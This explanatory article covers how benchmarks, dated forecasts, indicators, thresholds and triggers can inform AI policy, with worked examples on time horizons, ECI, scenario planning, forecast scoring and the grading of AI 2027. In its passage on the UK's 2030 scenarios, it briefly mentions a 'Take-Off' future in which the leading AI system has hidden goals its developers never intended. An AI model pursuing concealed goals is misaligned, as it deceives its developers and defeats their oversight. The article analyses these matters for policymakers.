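# Using Dated Forecasts and Benchmarks as Indicators for AI Policy

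## How forecasts, indicators, thresholds and triggers fit together

People who make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) follow its progress largely through numbers, such as benchmark scores and dated forecasts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. A dated forecast is a prediction of what will happen by a given date, such as the best model reaching a certain score by the end of 2028. An indicator is any quantity that people follow over time because they think it is informative about a capability, risk or effect of AI. A threshold is a value of an indicator that someone has marked in advance as significant. A trigger is a threshold with a stated response and a stated actor to carry it out.

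Companies have begun to tie obligations to such numbers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These documents set out which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Most of the frameworks are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to write parts of them into law.

### Why governments want such numbers

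In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and portable benefits would need years of legislative and administrative work before they could help anyone.

AI models can improve substantially within months. In mid-January 2026, the top model on one widely followed test was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer around five hours. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and managed tasks of about twelve hours at the same success rate. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if transformative AI systems arrive in the late 2020s.

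Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Agreeing on an indicator beforehand eases the dilemma a little, because most of the slow work (arguing about what would count as alarming, drafting the rule, hiring staff) can happen before the evidence comes in.

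### One invented example, from measurement to response

Suppose a country's officials worry that AI models good at repairing software will also be good at breaking into it. Everything in this example is made up.

A public institute collects 400 faults from real programs and gives each new model one attempt to repair each fault. Hidden tests check whether the repairs work, and a model that fixes 248 faults scores 62%. The set of faults and tests is a benchmark, and the score is a measurement. A single score has little use for policy, so the institute repeats the exercise every quarter and publishes the best score of any model on public sale, which rises from 47% to 55% to 62%. This series is an indicator. Because the policy concern is break-ins, using it relies on a guess that skill at repairing programs reflects skill at breaking into them. That guess is about the benchmark's construct validity,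 the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure.

In December 2026 a forecaster writes that there is a 55% chance that the published best score will reach 80% by the end of 2028. This is a testable forecast. It has a quantity, a source, a date and a probability, so an observation can count against it. If the forecaster had written "imagine a model that scores 80% in 2028", the 80% would have been an illustrative number, which makes an idea concrete without committing the forecaster to it. The forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written rule for deciding whether it came true. Without them, a company could announce 83% for an unreleased model that had ten attempts at each task, and two honest people could disagree about whether the forecast came true.

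An indicator value such as 80% becomes a threshold when someone marks it. Suppose the ministry ran trials in which amateurs tried to break into test networks with the help of various models, and the amateurs' success rose steeply once the model's repair score passed 80%. (The amateurs' gain over what they manage without AI is called uplift.) The ministry would then have a grounded threshold, which is one whose value comes from data linking the indicator to the outcome of concern. If the ministry had picked 80% because it is a round number, it would still have a threshold, but much less reason to care about it.

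Finally, parliament passes a law that sets a trigger. If the institute publishes a score of 80% or more for a model, the cybersecurity agency must, within 60 days, test that model against copies of the software that runs the country's water and power plants and report to the minister.

Removing the pieces one at a time shows what each is for. With a single measurement instead of a series, the ministry knows the score is 62% but not whether it is rising. Without a forecast to prompt preparations, the law still works, but the agency may first consider the matter on the day the score comes out. It then has 60 days to hire testers and build copies of a power plant's systems, which could easily take a year. Without a threshold, the score can rise to 68%, 74% and then 81%, and each quarter officials can reasonably decide to wait for the next result.

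The last piece, the actor with a duty, has also been missing in practice. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems have passed professional examinations and topped out tests built to stay hard for years, and that policy did not change dramatically in response to any single one. They therefore advise against treating indicators as automatic "trip wires", though others disagree. They do want some events to trigger reassessment, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. Either event, in their view, should make planners revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off. Both are sensible to watch, but as worded, neither example specifies who would do the measuring, and "half of AI research" could mean half the tasks, hours or results.

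### Median, mode and interval

The forecaster's 55% is part of a broader forecast of the year in which the best score first reaches 80%. Suppose the forecaster assigns 30% to 2027, 25% to 2028, 15% to 2029, 10% to 2030, 12% to 2031 to 2035, and 8% to later or never.

The mode is the most likely value, here 2027. The median is the point that splits the probability in half. The forecaster gives a 30% probability to dates through the end of 2027 and 55% to dates through the end of 2028, so the median falls in 2028. A 90% interval leaves out the most extreme 5% at each end. Here it begins early in 2027 and ends sometime after 2035, because dates through 2035 account for only 92% of the probability.

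A newspaper could accurately report the same forecast as "most likely in 2027", "even odds by 2028" or "may take beyond 2035". The difference matters to the agency because the "most likely" year has a 70% chance of passing without the event. If the agency has idle staff in December 2027, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong. Technology forecasts often have an early peak and a long tail of delays, which puts the most likely year (the mode) before the even-odds year (the median).

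A real forecast by Cotra has the same structure, but with task lengths in place of years. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the best model would complete with 50% success by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, and the 60% interval ran from about 15 hours (the 20th percentile) to about 40 (the 80th). Seven weeks later, with Opus 4.6 already at about twelve hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead. A vaguer prediction of "rapid progress in coding" would still have looked correct, so it would not have shown that progress was faster than Cotra had expected.

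### How to read a time horizon and an ECI score

The quantity Cotra was forecasting is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it to give benchmark results a meaning in human terms. Skilled people do a set of tasks against the clock. AI models then try the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve to each model's successes and failures, which slopes down as the tasks get longer. In its simplest form the curve is

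p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes 80%. With β = 1 and a 50% horizon of four hours, it would be one hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The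 tasks are self-contained and mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project.

The time horizon estimated for any one model is also rough. METR (2026) put Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval reflects uncertainty about an existing model, while a forecaster's interval reflects uncertainty about the future, and a policymaker who sets a threshold at eight hours has to account for both. One of the measure's main authors regards the slope of the long-run trend, a doubling roughly every seven months from 2019, as the important result. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) likewise found the doubling time robust and the individual horizons much less so. *On the estimation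 and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) showed that multiplying the horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same increase in difficulty.

By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. The November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

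Benchmarks commonly saturate, meaning they run out of hard tasks and the top models all score too high for the test to separate them. MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43%. By 2023 GPT-4 had scored 86.4%, and many later models scored in the high 80s.

The research group Epoch AI gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges results from 41 benchmarks into one scale. The scale allows comparison of an old model with a new one even if no single test suits both. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners had to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability value, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on how far its capability is above or below the difficulty, and a computer searches for the values that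 best fit all the known results together.

An ECI value is meaningful only in comparison with other models' values. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. A ten-point gap should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so a ten-point lead meant tasks about four times as long. Values can shift slightly as new results come in, even for a model with no new data, and Epoch AI may revisit the two anchor points. Anyone writing a threshold such as "ECI 160" into a rule would therefore need to specify which edition of the index counts.

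### Inputs, capabilities and effects

Benchmarks, time horizon and ECI all measure capability, meaning what a model can do in a test. Input measures track what goes into making models, mainly computing power ("compute") and investment. Effect measures track what happens once people use the models: productivity, jobs, and incidents such as cyberattacks carried out with AI tools.

Inputs are the earliest sign, since a data centre exists before the models trained in it, and perhaps the easiest to count. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and capital as highly robust signals, meaning consistent and independent, and rate specific predicted dates for human-level AI as low. But capability requires more than compute, and investors can be caught in a bubble. Most people care more about effects, which come late. The same study found that, as of early 2026, AI was making some workers more productive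 but the aggregate statistics did not yet show an effect.

The choice between capability and effect indicators depends on the policy's purpose. Sarma and colleagues would base security policy on demonstrated capability, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern from the day it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. Policy on jobs and training can wait for observed effects such as displacement and falling wages. They warn, however, that systems for paying and retraining people must exist beforehand, and that sudden automation could outpace them. A labour ministry might sensibly use a capability indicator to decide when to build these systems and an effect indicator to decide when to start using them.

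### Artificial canaries

Choosing among the hundreds of available measures is a separate problem. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) was one of the first systematic proposals for solving it, and describes how one might identify early warning signs in AI. The title refers to the canaries miners once took underground to warn them of bad air, an image Oren Etzioni and Allan Dafoe had already applied to AI.

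The method starts from an event that people want to be warned about. Experts list the milestones on the way to it, preferably by describing the limitations of current methods, which they know from their daily work. They then draw a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would enable progress on the second. The canaries, or early warning signs, are the milestones with many outgoing arrows and the bottlenecks that all later milestones depend on.

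Cremer and Whittlestone sketched two cases. In the first, voter manipulation, they supposed that clumsy conversation limited automated social media accounts, so progress in a skill such as detecting sentiment in text might be the indicator to watch. In the second, AI that performs like an average adult on economically relevant tasks, they used interviews with 25 experts to identify three candidate indicators, including flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new settings. They mapped this second case themselves, rather than with the group of experts the method calls for, and described the map as far from definitive.

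A canary in this sense is less than a trigger. It has no date or probability, and Cremer and Whittlestone mainly wanted it to prompt closer monitoring and public deliberation that includes the people the technology will affect. But a canary comes with a reason for watching it over something else, which a list of popular benchmarks lacks. They preferred to set the bar for a canary low and accept some false alarms, and they admitted that a good map of milestones might also help developers reach them faster. The proposal also depends on some delay between the warning and the event. If one capability unlocks the next within weeks, the warning leaves little time to respond.

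## Telling testable forecasts from illustrative numbers

The early warning signs that Cremer and Whittlestone proposed have no dates or probabilities, so no outcome by a given year could prove them wrong. That is fine if they serve only as prompts to look more closely. Problems arise when officials plan around an illustrative figure as if it were a forecast, or dismiss a real forecast because they took it for an example.

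### The parts of a testable forecast

The invented forecast of a 55% chance that the best published repair score will reach 80% by the end of 2028 includes a quantity, a source, a value, a date and a probability. The only other part a testable forecast needs is resolution criteria, which the forecaster can supply by adopting the institute's rules (one attempt per fault, only models on public sale).

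Most claims are harder to classify, but it often helps to ask what observation, by what date, would count against the claim, and who decides. The observation need not refute the claim, since a single result rarely refutes a probability forecast. If someone gives an event a 55% chance and it doesn't happen, their forecast looks only slightly worse, because they also gave a 45% chance to that outcome.

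People often forget to settle who will decide whether a forecast came true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tries to fill that gap with a public log of well-known predictions about AI, each with a written grading rule and dated evidence. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts and marked one as a hit, a prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. That rule was easy to write. It required an AI built before the contest to reach the gold-medal cutoff under competition conditions. Google DeepMind's model scored 35 out of 42, exactly the cutoff.

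A harder entry to grade is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Under the ledger's rule, the forecast was correct if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. Their number in the United States rose from 30,723 to 36,024, so the verdict is "missed". That seems fair for Hinton's advice, but his prediction was about who does the job better, and headcount is a poor measure of that. Anyone who writes a grading rule after the forecast has to choose what to measure, and that choice can decide the result.

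### Five kinds of claim that look alike

The same figure can appear in five kinds of claim. Here is the invented 80% repair score in each of them.

| Kind of claim | How it might read | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability forecast | "There is a 55% chance that the best published score reaches 80% by the end of 2028." | A best score below 80% at that date, to a degree that depends on the 55% |
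| Conditional forecast | "If chip exports stay restricted, the chance is 35%." | The score at that date, but only if the restrictions stay |
| Most-likely storyline | "In 2028 a model passes 80%, and the first AI-led break-ins follow that autumn." | Events that go another way, though the author expected some of that |
| Planning scenario | "Suppose that by 2028 any amateur can buy a model that scores 80%. Does our emergency plan hold?" | Nothing that happens by 2028, only an argument that the situation is impossible or useless to plan for |
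| Illustrative number | "A model might score, say, 80%." | Nothing |

Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts. They point out that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular policy would change that probability. Asking forecasters for the probability with and without the policy gets closer to what a minister needs to know. But only one of the two conditions can occur, so half of the answers can never be scored. The difference between the two probabilities also may not be the policy's effect, since a government might restrict exports because models are already improving fast.

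### The UK's five scenarios for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five futures for planning without assigning them probabilities. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", AI progress slows after 2028. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", progress continues until AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but unemployment stays stable in the first and climbs to recession levels in the second. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and the leading system has hidden goals that its developers never intended.

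The office treats the likelihood of each scenario as "outside the scope". Probabilities would also be hard to assign later because of how the scenarios were built. For the first edition, in 2023, the team took five major uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. (The 2026 edition updates that set and treats job displacement as a sixth uncertainty.) A set chosen for variety may include an unlikely scenario and leave out two likely ones that resemble each other. The scenarios also overlap, so their probabilities would not add up to 100%. Finally, they leave out any new action by the UK government, although it will certainly act before 2030.

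The "Transformation Economy" scenario succeeds if departments learn something by testing their plans against it, even if unemployment in 2030 turns out to be low. The office suggests asking where a plan breaks down in each future, and what a department would have to measure to know which future is approaching. Those measurements can then serve as indicators.

Yet the same document contains what look like real predictions. One of its key findings is that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated toward 2030". This implies that the "Open Frontier" scenario, in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier, is unlikely. The office asks readers not to interpret such findings as predictions, but "is expected to" is hard to read any other way. A careful reader therefore has to apply the test to each sentence rather than rely on how the document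 describes itself.

Planning scenarios can also contain exact figures. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes its AI scenarios as "not predictive". It still defines automated AI research as AI that can speed up the whole research process at least threefold, and a powerful open model as one trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. The team needed sharp boundaries because it built the scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 possible combinations. The method would work much the same with a fourfold threshold. The threefold figure is part of a definition, so it is not evidence that danger begins at that speed-up.

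### The most likely year is usually wrong

A storyline is harder to classify because its author means it as a prediction of sorts. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years and "never". The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total (20, 35, 45, 55) first passes 50%. A forecaster who sets a story in 2027 has chosen the most likely single year, but still sees an 80% chance that the event won't happen that year.

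*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a much-discussed scenario about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work that people can. It describes AI systems that take over coding, then AI research, and soon far exceed human ability. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy", but it also says that being concrete means "depicting one of many possible futures".

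Eli Lifland, who worked on AI 2027, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague account is more likely to be true, while a detailed one offers specific hypotheses, even if any particular one is unlikely. When the team began writing, the scenario's timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast. His median had moved later by publication, but the team still saw 2027 as close to the most likely year.

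A title is too short to include any of this. The launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, summarised the plot in phrases such as "we think that 2025 and 2026 will see", which sound like an ordinary forecast. When the team later published new dates, newspapers reported a postponement. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* is typical, although its text mentioned that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines.

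Much of the reported delay came from comparing two different statistics. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a response from the scenario's own team, names the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror among the outlets that compared the old mode with a newer median-based figure. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. These are real delays of about two and a half and three and a half years, but a reader who compares the 2027 in the scenario's title with Lifland's new median gets a delay of eight years. Sarma and colleagues cite the clarification but still describe Kokotajlo's shift as one from about 2027 to about 2030.

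The team is partly to blame. They concede that they did not report their old medians very prominently, and they added a note about the mode to the scenario only in November 2025. By then, Kokotajlo thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

### Scoring a forecast

If a claim does include a probability, anyone can score it once the outcome is known. The usual measure for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

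Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A forecaster who said 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Giving 80% to an event that does not happen costs 0.64.

When forecasts are scored by the squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance. Reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 100% to sound bold raises the expected score to 0.20, and hedging at 50% raises it to 0.25.

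Scoring is also a fairer way to judge a forecaster's most likely year than going by the headline. If 2027 passes without the event, a forecaster who gave that year 20% scores 0.04, the same as for giving 80% to something that happens. Someone who only announced "2027" gave no probability to score. A grader could read the announcement as certainty, for a score of 1, or as barely more likely than not, for about 0.26, but the grader would be making up the probability.

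Anyone can get an excellent (low) average score by giving a 1% chance to events that nobody expects, so scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions.

### What counts as 90% of the code

Missing probabilities are a smaller problem than missing definitions, as a famous prediction about programming shows. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Of a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, Amodei said: "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, "we may be" in a world where it writes essentially all of it. The claim has a value and a date, but no probability, and it leaves open whose code counts. (In the same talk Amodei gave "70 or 80 percent" confidence to a much looser claim, that within two to four years models would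 be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields.)

Six months later, whether the prediction had come true depended on which code it covered. The Information took it to cover all code everywhere and asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, about it. Claude gave the prediction an F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and only 20% to 25% of the code that made it into production. In October, Amodei told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when pressed, he limited this to "many teams".

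Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* also took the claim to be about Anthropic, which is the charitable reading, and still judged it wrong. The AI safety group drew on public remarks and private conversations with employees to estimate that AI wrote roughly 50% of merged lines (those accepted into a shared code base). If every useful line counted, including single-use scripts, the share was probably closer to 90%. AI Forecast Ledger lists the prediction as missed.

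Later figures still differed. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, put the company's share at "pretty much 100%". Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* gives 70% to 90% of code written "with Claude Code assistance", which might include lines that a person largely wrote. Anthropic published a more careful count in June 2026. According to a summary by The State of AI, a small news site, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production code base in May. That is less than Cherny's figure from four months earlier, probably because it counts one defined thing.

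Even a settled count of AI-written code would be a poor measure of AI's effect on programmers' work. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), written a year after the prediction, accepts that AI may well write 90% of new lines. But much of that code belongs to apps and services that nobody would otherwise have written, so it did not replace anything. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI did write 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because easily produced, low-value code inflates the total. The group still thinks merged lines are worth tracking, since they are easier to measure than the speed-up.

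### Examples in policy documents

Policy documents often introduce a figure with "for example" or "e.g.", which leaves unclear whether it is a forecast or an illustration. Sarma and colleagues give two such examples of events they think should prompt a reassessment: AI completing multiweek software projects alone, and AI automating more than half of AI research. These are conditions for revising a view rather than forecasts, since neither has a date or a probability.

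One way to identify an illustrative number is to change it and see whether the claim changes too. The study's recommendation would be the same if it had put the research share at 40% or 60%, so that share is illustrative. Amodei's prediction, by contrast, would have been different and easier to meet if he had said 60%.

An agency that wants to adopt such an example must first fill in the missing details. Two weeks of work is about 80 hours, but if the agency uses METR's time horizon, it must also choose a success rate. On the simple curve with β = 1, a model that completes 80-hour projects half the time reaches an 80% success rate only on 20-hour projects. Closing that gap takes two doublings, or 14 months at the long-run rate, so two agencies could adopt the same two-week trigger, one at 50% and the other at 80%, and see it go off more than a year apart.

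For the research trigger, the study's table of indicators narrows "AI research" to the share of research and engineering tasks that AI has "substantially automated", but "substantially" is still open to interpretation. A company's lobbyist or critic could cite Anthropic's 80% figure for merged code and claim that AI has already met the trigger, although, according to the same table, people still direct research strategy and generate new hypotheses.

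### How an illustration hardens into a fact

When people repeat a number, they usually drop or change some of the words that qualified it. Amodei's October remark about "many teams" became "most teams" in the opening sentence of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, and the headline left out the teams. Reports of the June 2026 count also varied. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put 80% in its headline, while The Decoder had over 90% in the headline and more than 80% in the text. The State of AI found a retelling in which 80% of the merged code had become 80% of the engineers, who had supposedly moved to working through AI agents. Anthropic had measured the code, and the claim about engineers was someone else's inference.

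These numbers at least began as measurements or estimates. Illustrative numbers are easier to mistake for forecasts, because only a word or two, such as "e.g.", "say" or "suppose", marks them as illustrative. In the UK government's "Transformation Economy" scenario, only half of displaced workers find new employment. A briefing note could mention "a government scenario in which half of displaced workers stay unemployed", and a speech could then attribute the half to "the government's own figures", with both citing an official document. A placeholder probability in a risk model can gain authority in the same way.

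The best way to keep an illustrative number from being mistaken for a measured one is to copy the source's verb along with the number. "The office supposes that half find work" is barely longer than "half find work", and the next reader can tell from it that the figure did not come from a survey.

### Rewriting a vague claim

The code prediction shows how much a usable rewrite has to settle. Redwood Research would count the kind of code that employees write or might plausibly have written, as measured by what gets merged. It would leave out code that models generate during their own training, synthetic data and probably one-off scripts. It would include extra work that people would not otherwise have bothered to do. The group also inferred a probability: "three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half, which makes the event perhaps 65% likely within six. With those choices,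 the March 2025 remark might have read:

> There is a 65% chance that AI models will write at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's production code between 11 August and 10 September 2025. Anthropic will publish the share and its counting method by 31 October. An auditor named today will settle disputes. If Anthropic publishes no figure, the forecast counts as failed.

The last sentence matters because a company could otherwise avoid a bad result by disclosing nothing. On Redwood Research's estimate of about 50%, this forecast fails and scores 0.65² ≈ 0.42. If the rule had counted every useful line and the share had reached 90%, the same forecast would have scored 0.35² ≈ 0.12, so the penalty could more than triple depending on the missing definition.

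The rewritten claim is also narrower, because Amodei was answering a question about jobs and it covers only lines of code at one company. Broader claims are harder to make testable. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to do so for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI", which by Amodei's description would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. Mathematicians can check the proofs, but the test would need judges for the novels and a rule for whether the prediction comes true if AI only proves the theorems by the deadline.

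### In defence of illustrative numbers

Some figures that fail the test can still be useful to policymakers. The Government Office for Science argues that more data or calculated probabilities cannot resolve some deep uncertainties. Sarma and colleagues compare AI planning with defence, where officials prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. When the UK health department adapted the five scenarios, it assumed highly capable AI, kept the three futures that contain it, and asked how hospitals and care services would cope.

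An exact figure also exposes an assumption that a vague phrase would hide. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a labour ministry plans for 600,000 displaced office workers, half of whom find no new job, and that supporting each worker without a new job costs £12,000 a year. The ministry would need £3.6 billion a year. A budget of £2.4 billion would cover only 200,000 people, so the plan would fail if more than a third of the displaced workers found no new job. That threshold is useful even if nobody knows what the true share will be. A critic who finds "half" absurd can also substitute another figure and check whether the budget is still sufficient, which would be impossible if the plan said only that "many workers may struggle".

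This defence weakens when different scenarios require different spending. A ministry that can afford either a large retraining scheme or a reserve for unemployment benefits, but not both, has to decide which scenario to take more seriously. If it treats all five alike, it has in effect given each a 20% probability. The Government Office for Science recommends looking for actions that help in several scenarios, which works well for decisions such as hiring technical staff. For the remaining choices, someone has to assign each scenario a probability, and should write it down in a form that others can score.

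## Grading a dated scenario: AI 2027

Calculating a Brier score requires a probability, and most of the dated statements in AI 2027 don't include one. They give a value and a rough date, such as 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025. A grader could mark each statement true or false at its deadline, but then a prediction that comes true three weeks late would count the same as one that never comes true. The scenario's team, the AI Futures Project, instead estimated how fast real-world progress is compared with progress in the scenario.

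### How the pace multiplier works

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a four-step method. First, forecasters write a detailed trajectory of the future. (For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over.) Second, they wait. Third, they check whether events are roughly following the story and, if so, estimate how fast. Fourth, they move the remaining dates earlier or later to match.

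The third step applies only if events are broadly following the scenario, since otherwise the pace means little. The team therefore also checked the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 and judged most of them to be on pace. For example, AI agents were impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, and many companies found uses for them anyway. However, the race between companies was closer than in the scenario, with rivals up to two months behind the leader instead of three to nine.

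For the numbers, the team estimates a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A value of 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. One natural way to calculate it is

m = (time the scenario took to reach a value) / (time the real world took)

Company valuations are a simple test. In the scenario, published in April 2025, leading companies are worth $500 billion by June, two or three months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months. If we take the scenario's interval as 2.5 months, actual progress was about 42% as fast as the scenario's (2.5/6 ≈ 0.42), close to Lifland's figure of 44% for valuations.

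### The February 2026 grades

The first grading used data up to the end of 2025 and put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, with large differences between categories.

| Category | In AI 2027 | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (SWE-bench Verified) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Two versions of the curve | Slightly ahead of one, well behind the other | 1.04 or 0.66 |
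| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October | 0.44 |
| Compute | Rapid growth | Mostly as predicted, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's | Mostly on pace |
| Uplift in AI software research | A growing speed-up from AI | About the level the team had assumed for the start | 0.17 |

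Revenue and valuation averaged 0.80. If that is a simple average, revenue was about 1.16, so 0.80 is not close to either value.

On these measures, AI progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario. Most other forecasters expected too little progress, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. An exception was SWE-bench Verified, where respondents to a separate survey predicted a best score of 88% by the end of 2025 and the actual best was 81%.

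### One benchmark, four multipliers

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real faults in open-source software. AI 2027 predicted a rise from 72% to 85%, a gain of 13 points. The best actual score was 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1. That was a gain of 2.5 points, about 19% of the predicted gain.

The multiplier compares speeds, so a share of the predicted gain still has to be converted into a pace. If the scenario's score rose in a straight line over the five months from April to the end of August, it would have passed 74.5% after about one month. The actual score did not reach that level until August, so the ratio of times is also about 0.2. The two calculations agree on this item, provided the grader checks at the deadline.

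The two measures differ more by the end of December. The best score had then reached 81%, a gain of 9 of the predicted 13 points, or 0.69. On the same straight line, the scenario reached 81% after three and a half months, while actual progress took up to nine months, so the pace was about 0.38. Grading the same forecast four months later would have doubled this pace multiplier.

The result also depends on the starting value and the number of attempts a model gets. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, used the 82% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached in September with parallel attempts, where a scoring model picks the best of several tries. One reader replied that such scores had risen by 12 points in six months, whereas the scenario needed 15 in five. That is two points a month instead of three, or 0.67 of the scenario's pace. The same reader doubted that parallel attempts should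 count, and noted that the best entry on the benchmark's website in April 2025 scored only 65.4%. From that starting value, 74.5% is 0.46 of the way to 85%.

All four answers (0.19, 0.38, 0.46 and 0.67) are below 1, so this benchmark rose more slowly than in the scenario, though how much more slowly depends on the grader.

### What moves the average

Seven of the team's 15 numerical predictions were about compute. If every prediction counts equally, compute has nearly half the weight, and the mean pace is 75%, with a median of 84%. The team instead combined the results within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. It argues that most of its uncertainty is about how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and that other indicators track capability directly. This is a sensible reason to give compute less weight, but someone planning electricity supply for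 data centres might reasonably prefer the equally weighted average.

The time horizon has two multipliers because the team published an erroneous graph. The real time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the team's April 2025 model, among those that reach superhuman coding in March 2027. An outside critic had pointed out that the graph did not match the model, and the team paid a $500 bounty for that and other corrections. Either curve could count as the prediction, since the graph is what readers saw and the model is what the team believed. In an average of five equally weighted categories, switching curves would change the result by almost eight percentage points.

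The uplift figure has a different problem, because the team's 0.17 compares its latest estimate with a starting value it no longer believes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team thought in April 2025 that AI was making research 30% faster, and predicted 60% by December. It later concludes that the true figures were 10% in April and 35% in December. The speed-up grew by 25 points out of a predicted 30, a pace of 0.83. But measured from the original 30%, it grew by only five points, a pace of 0.17. Kokotajlo has explained the real 0.17 in much the same way, saying that uplift rose at about the rate the team expected but was lower throughout. Nobody can observe uplift directly, and the available studies and staff surveys disagree, so both the starting and latest values are educated guesses.

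### The August 2026 grades

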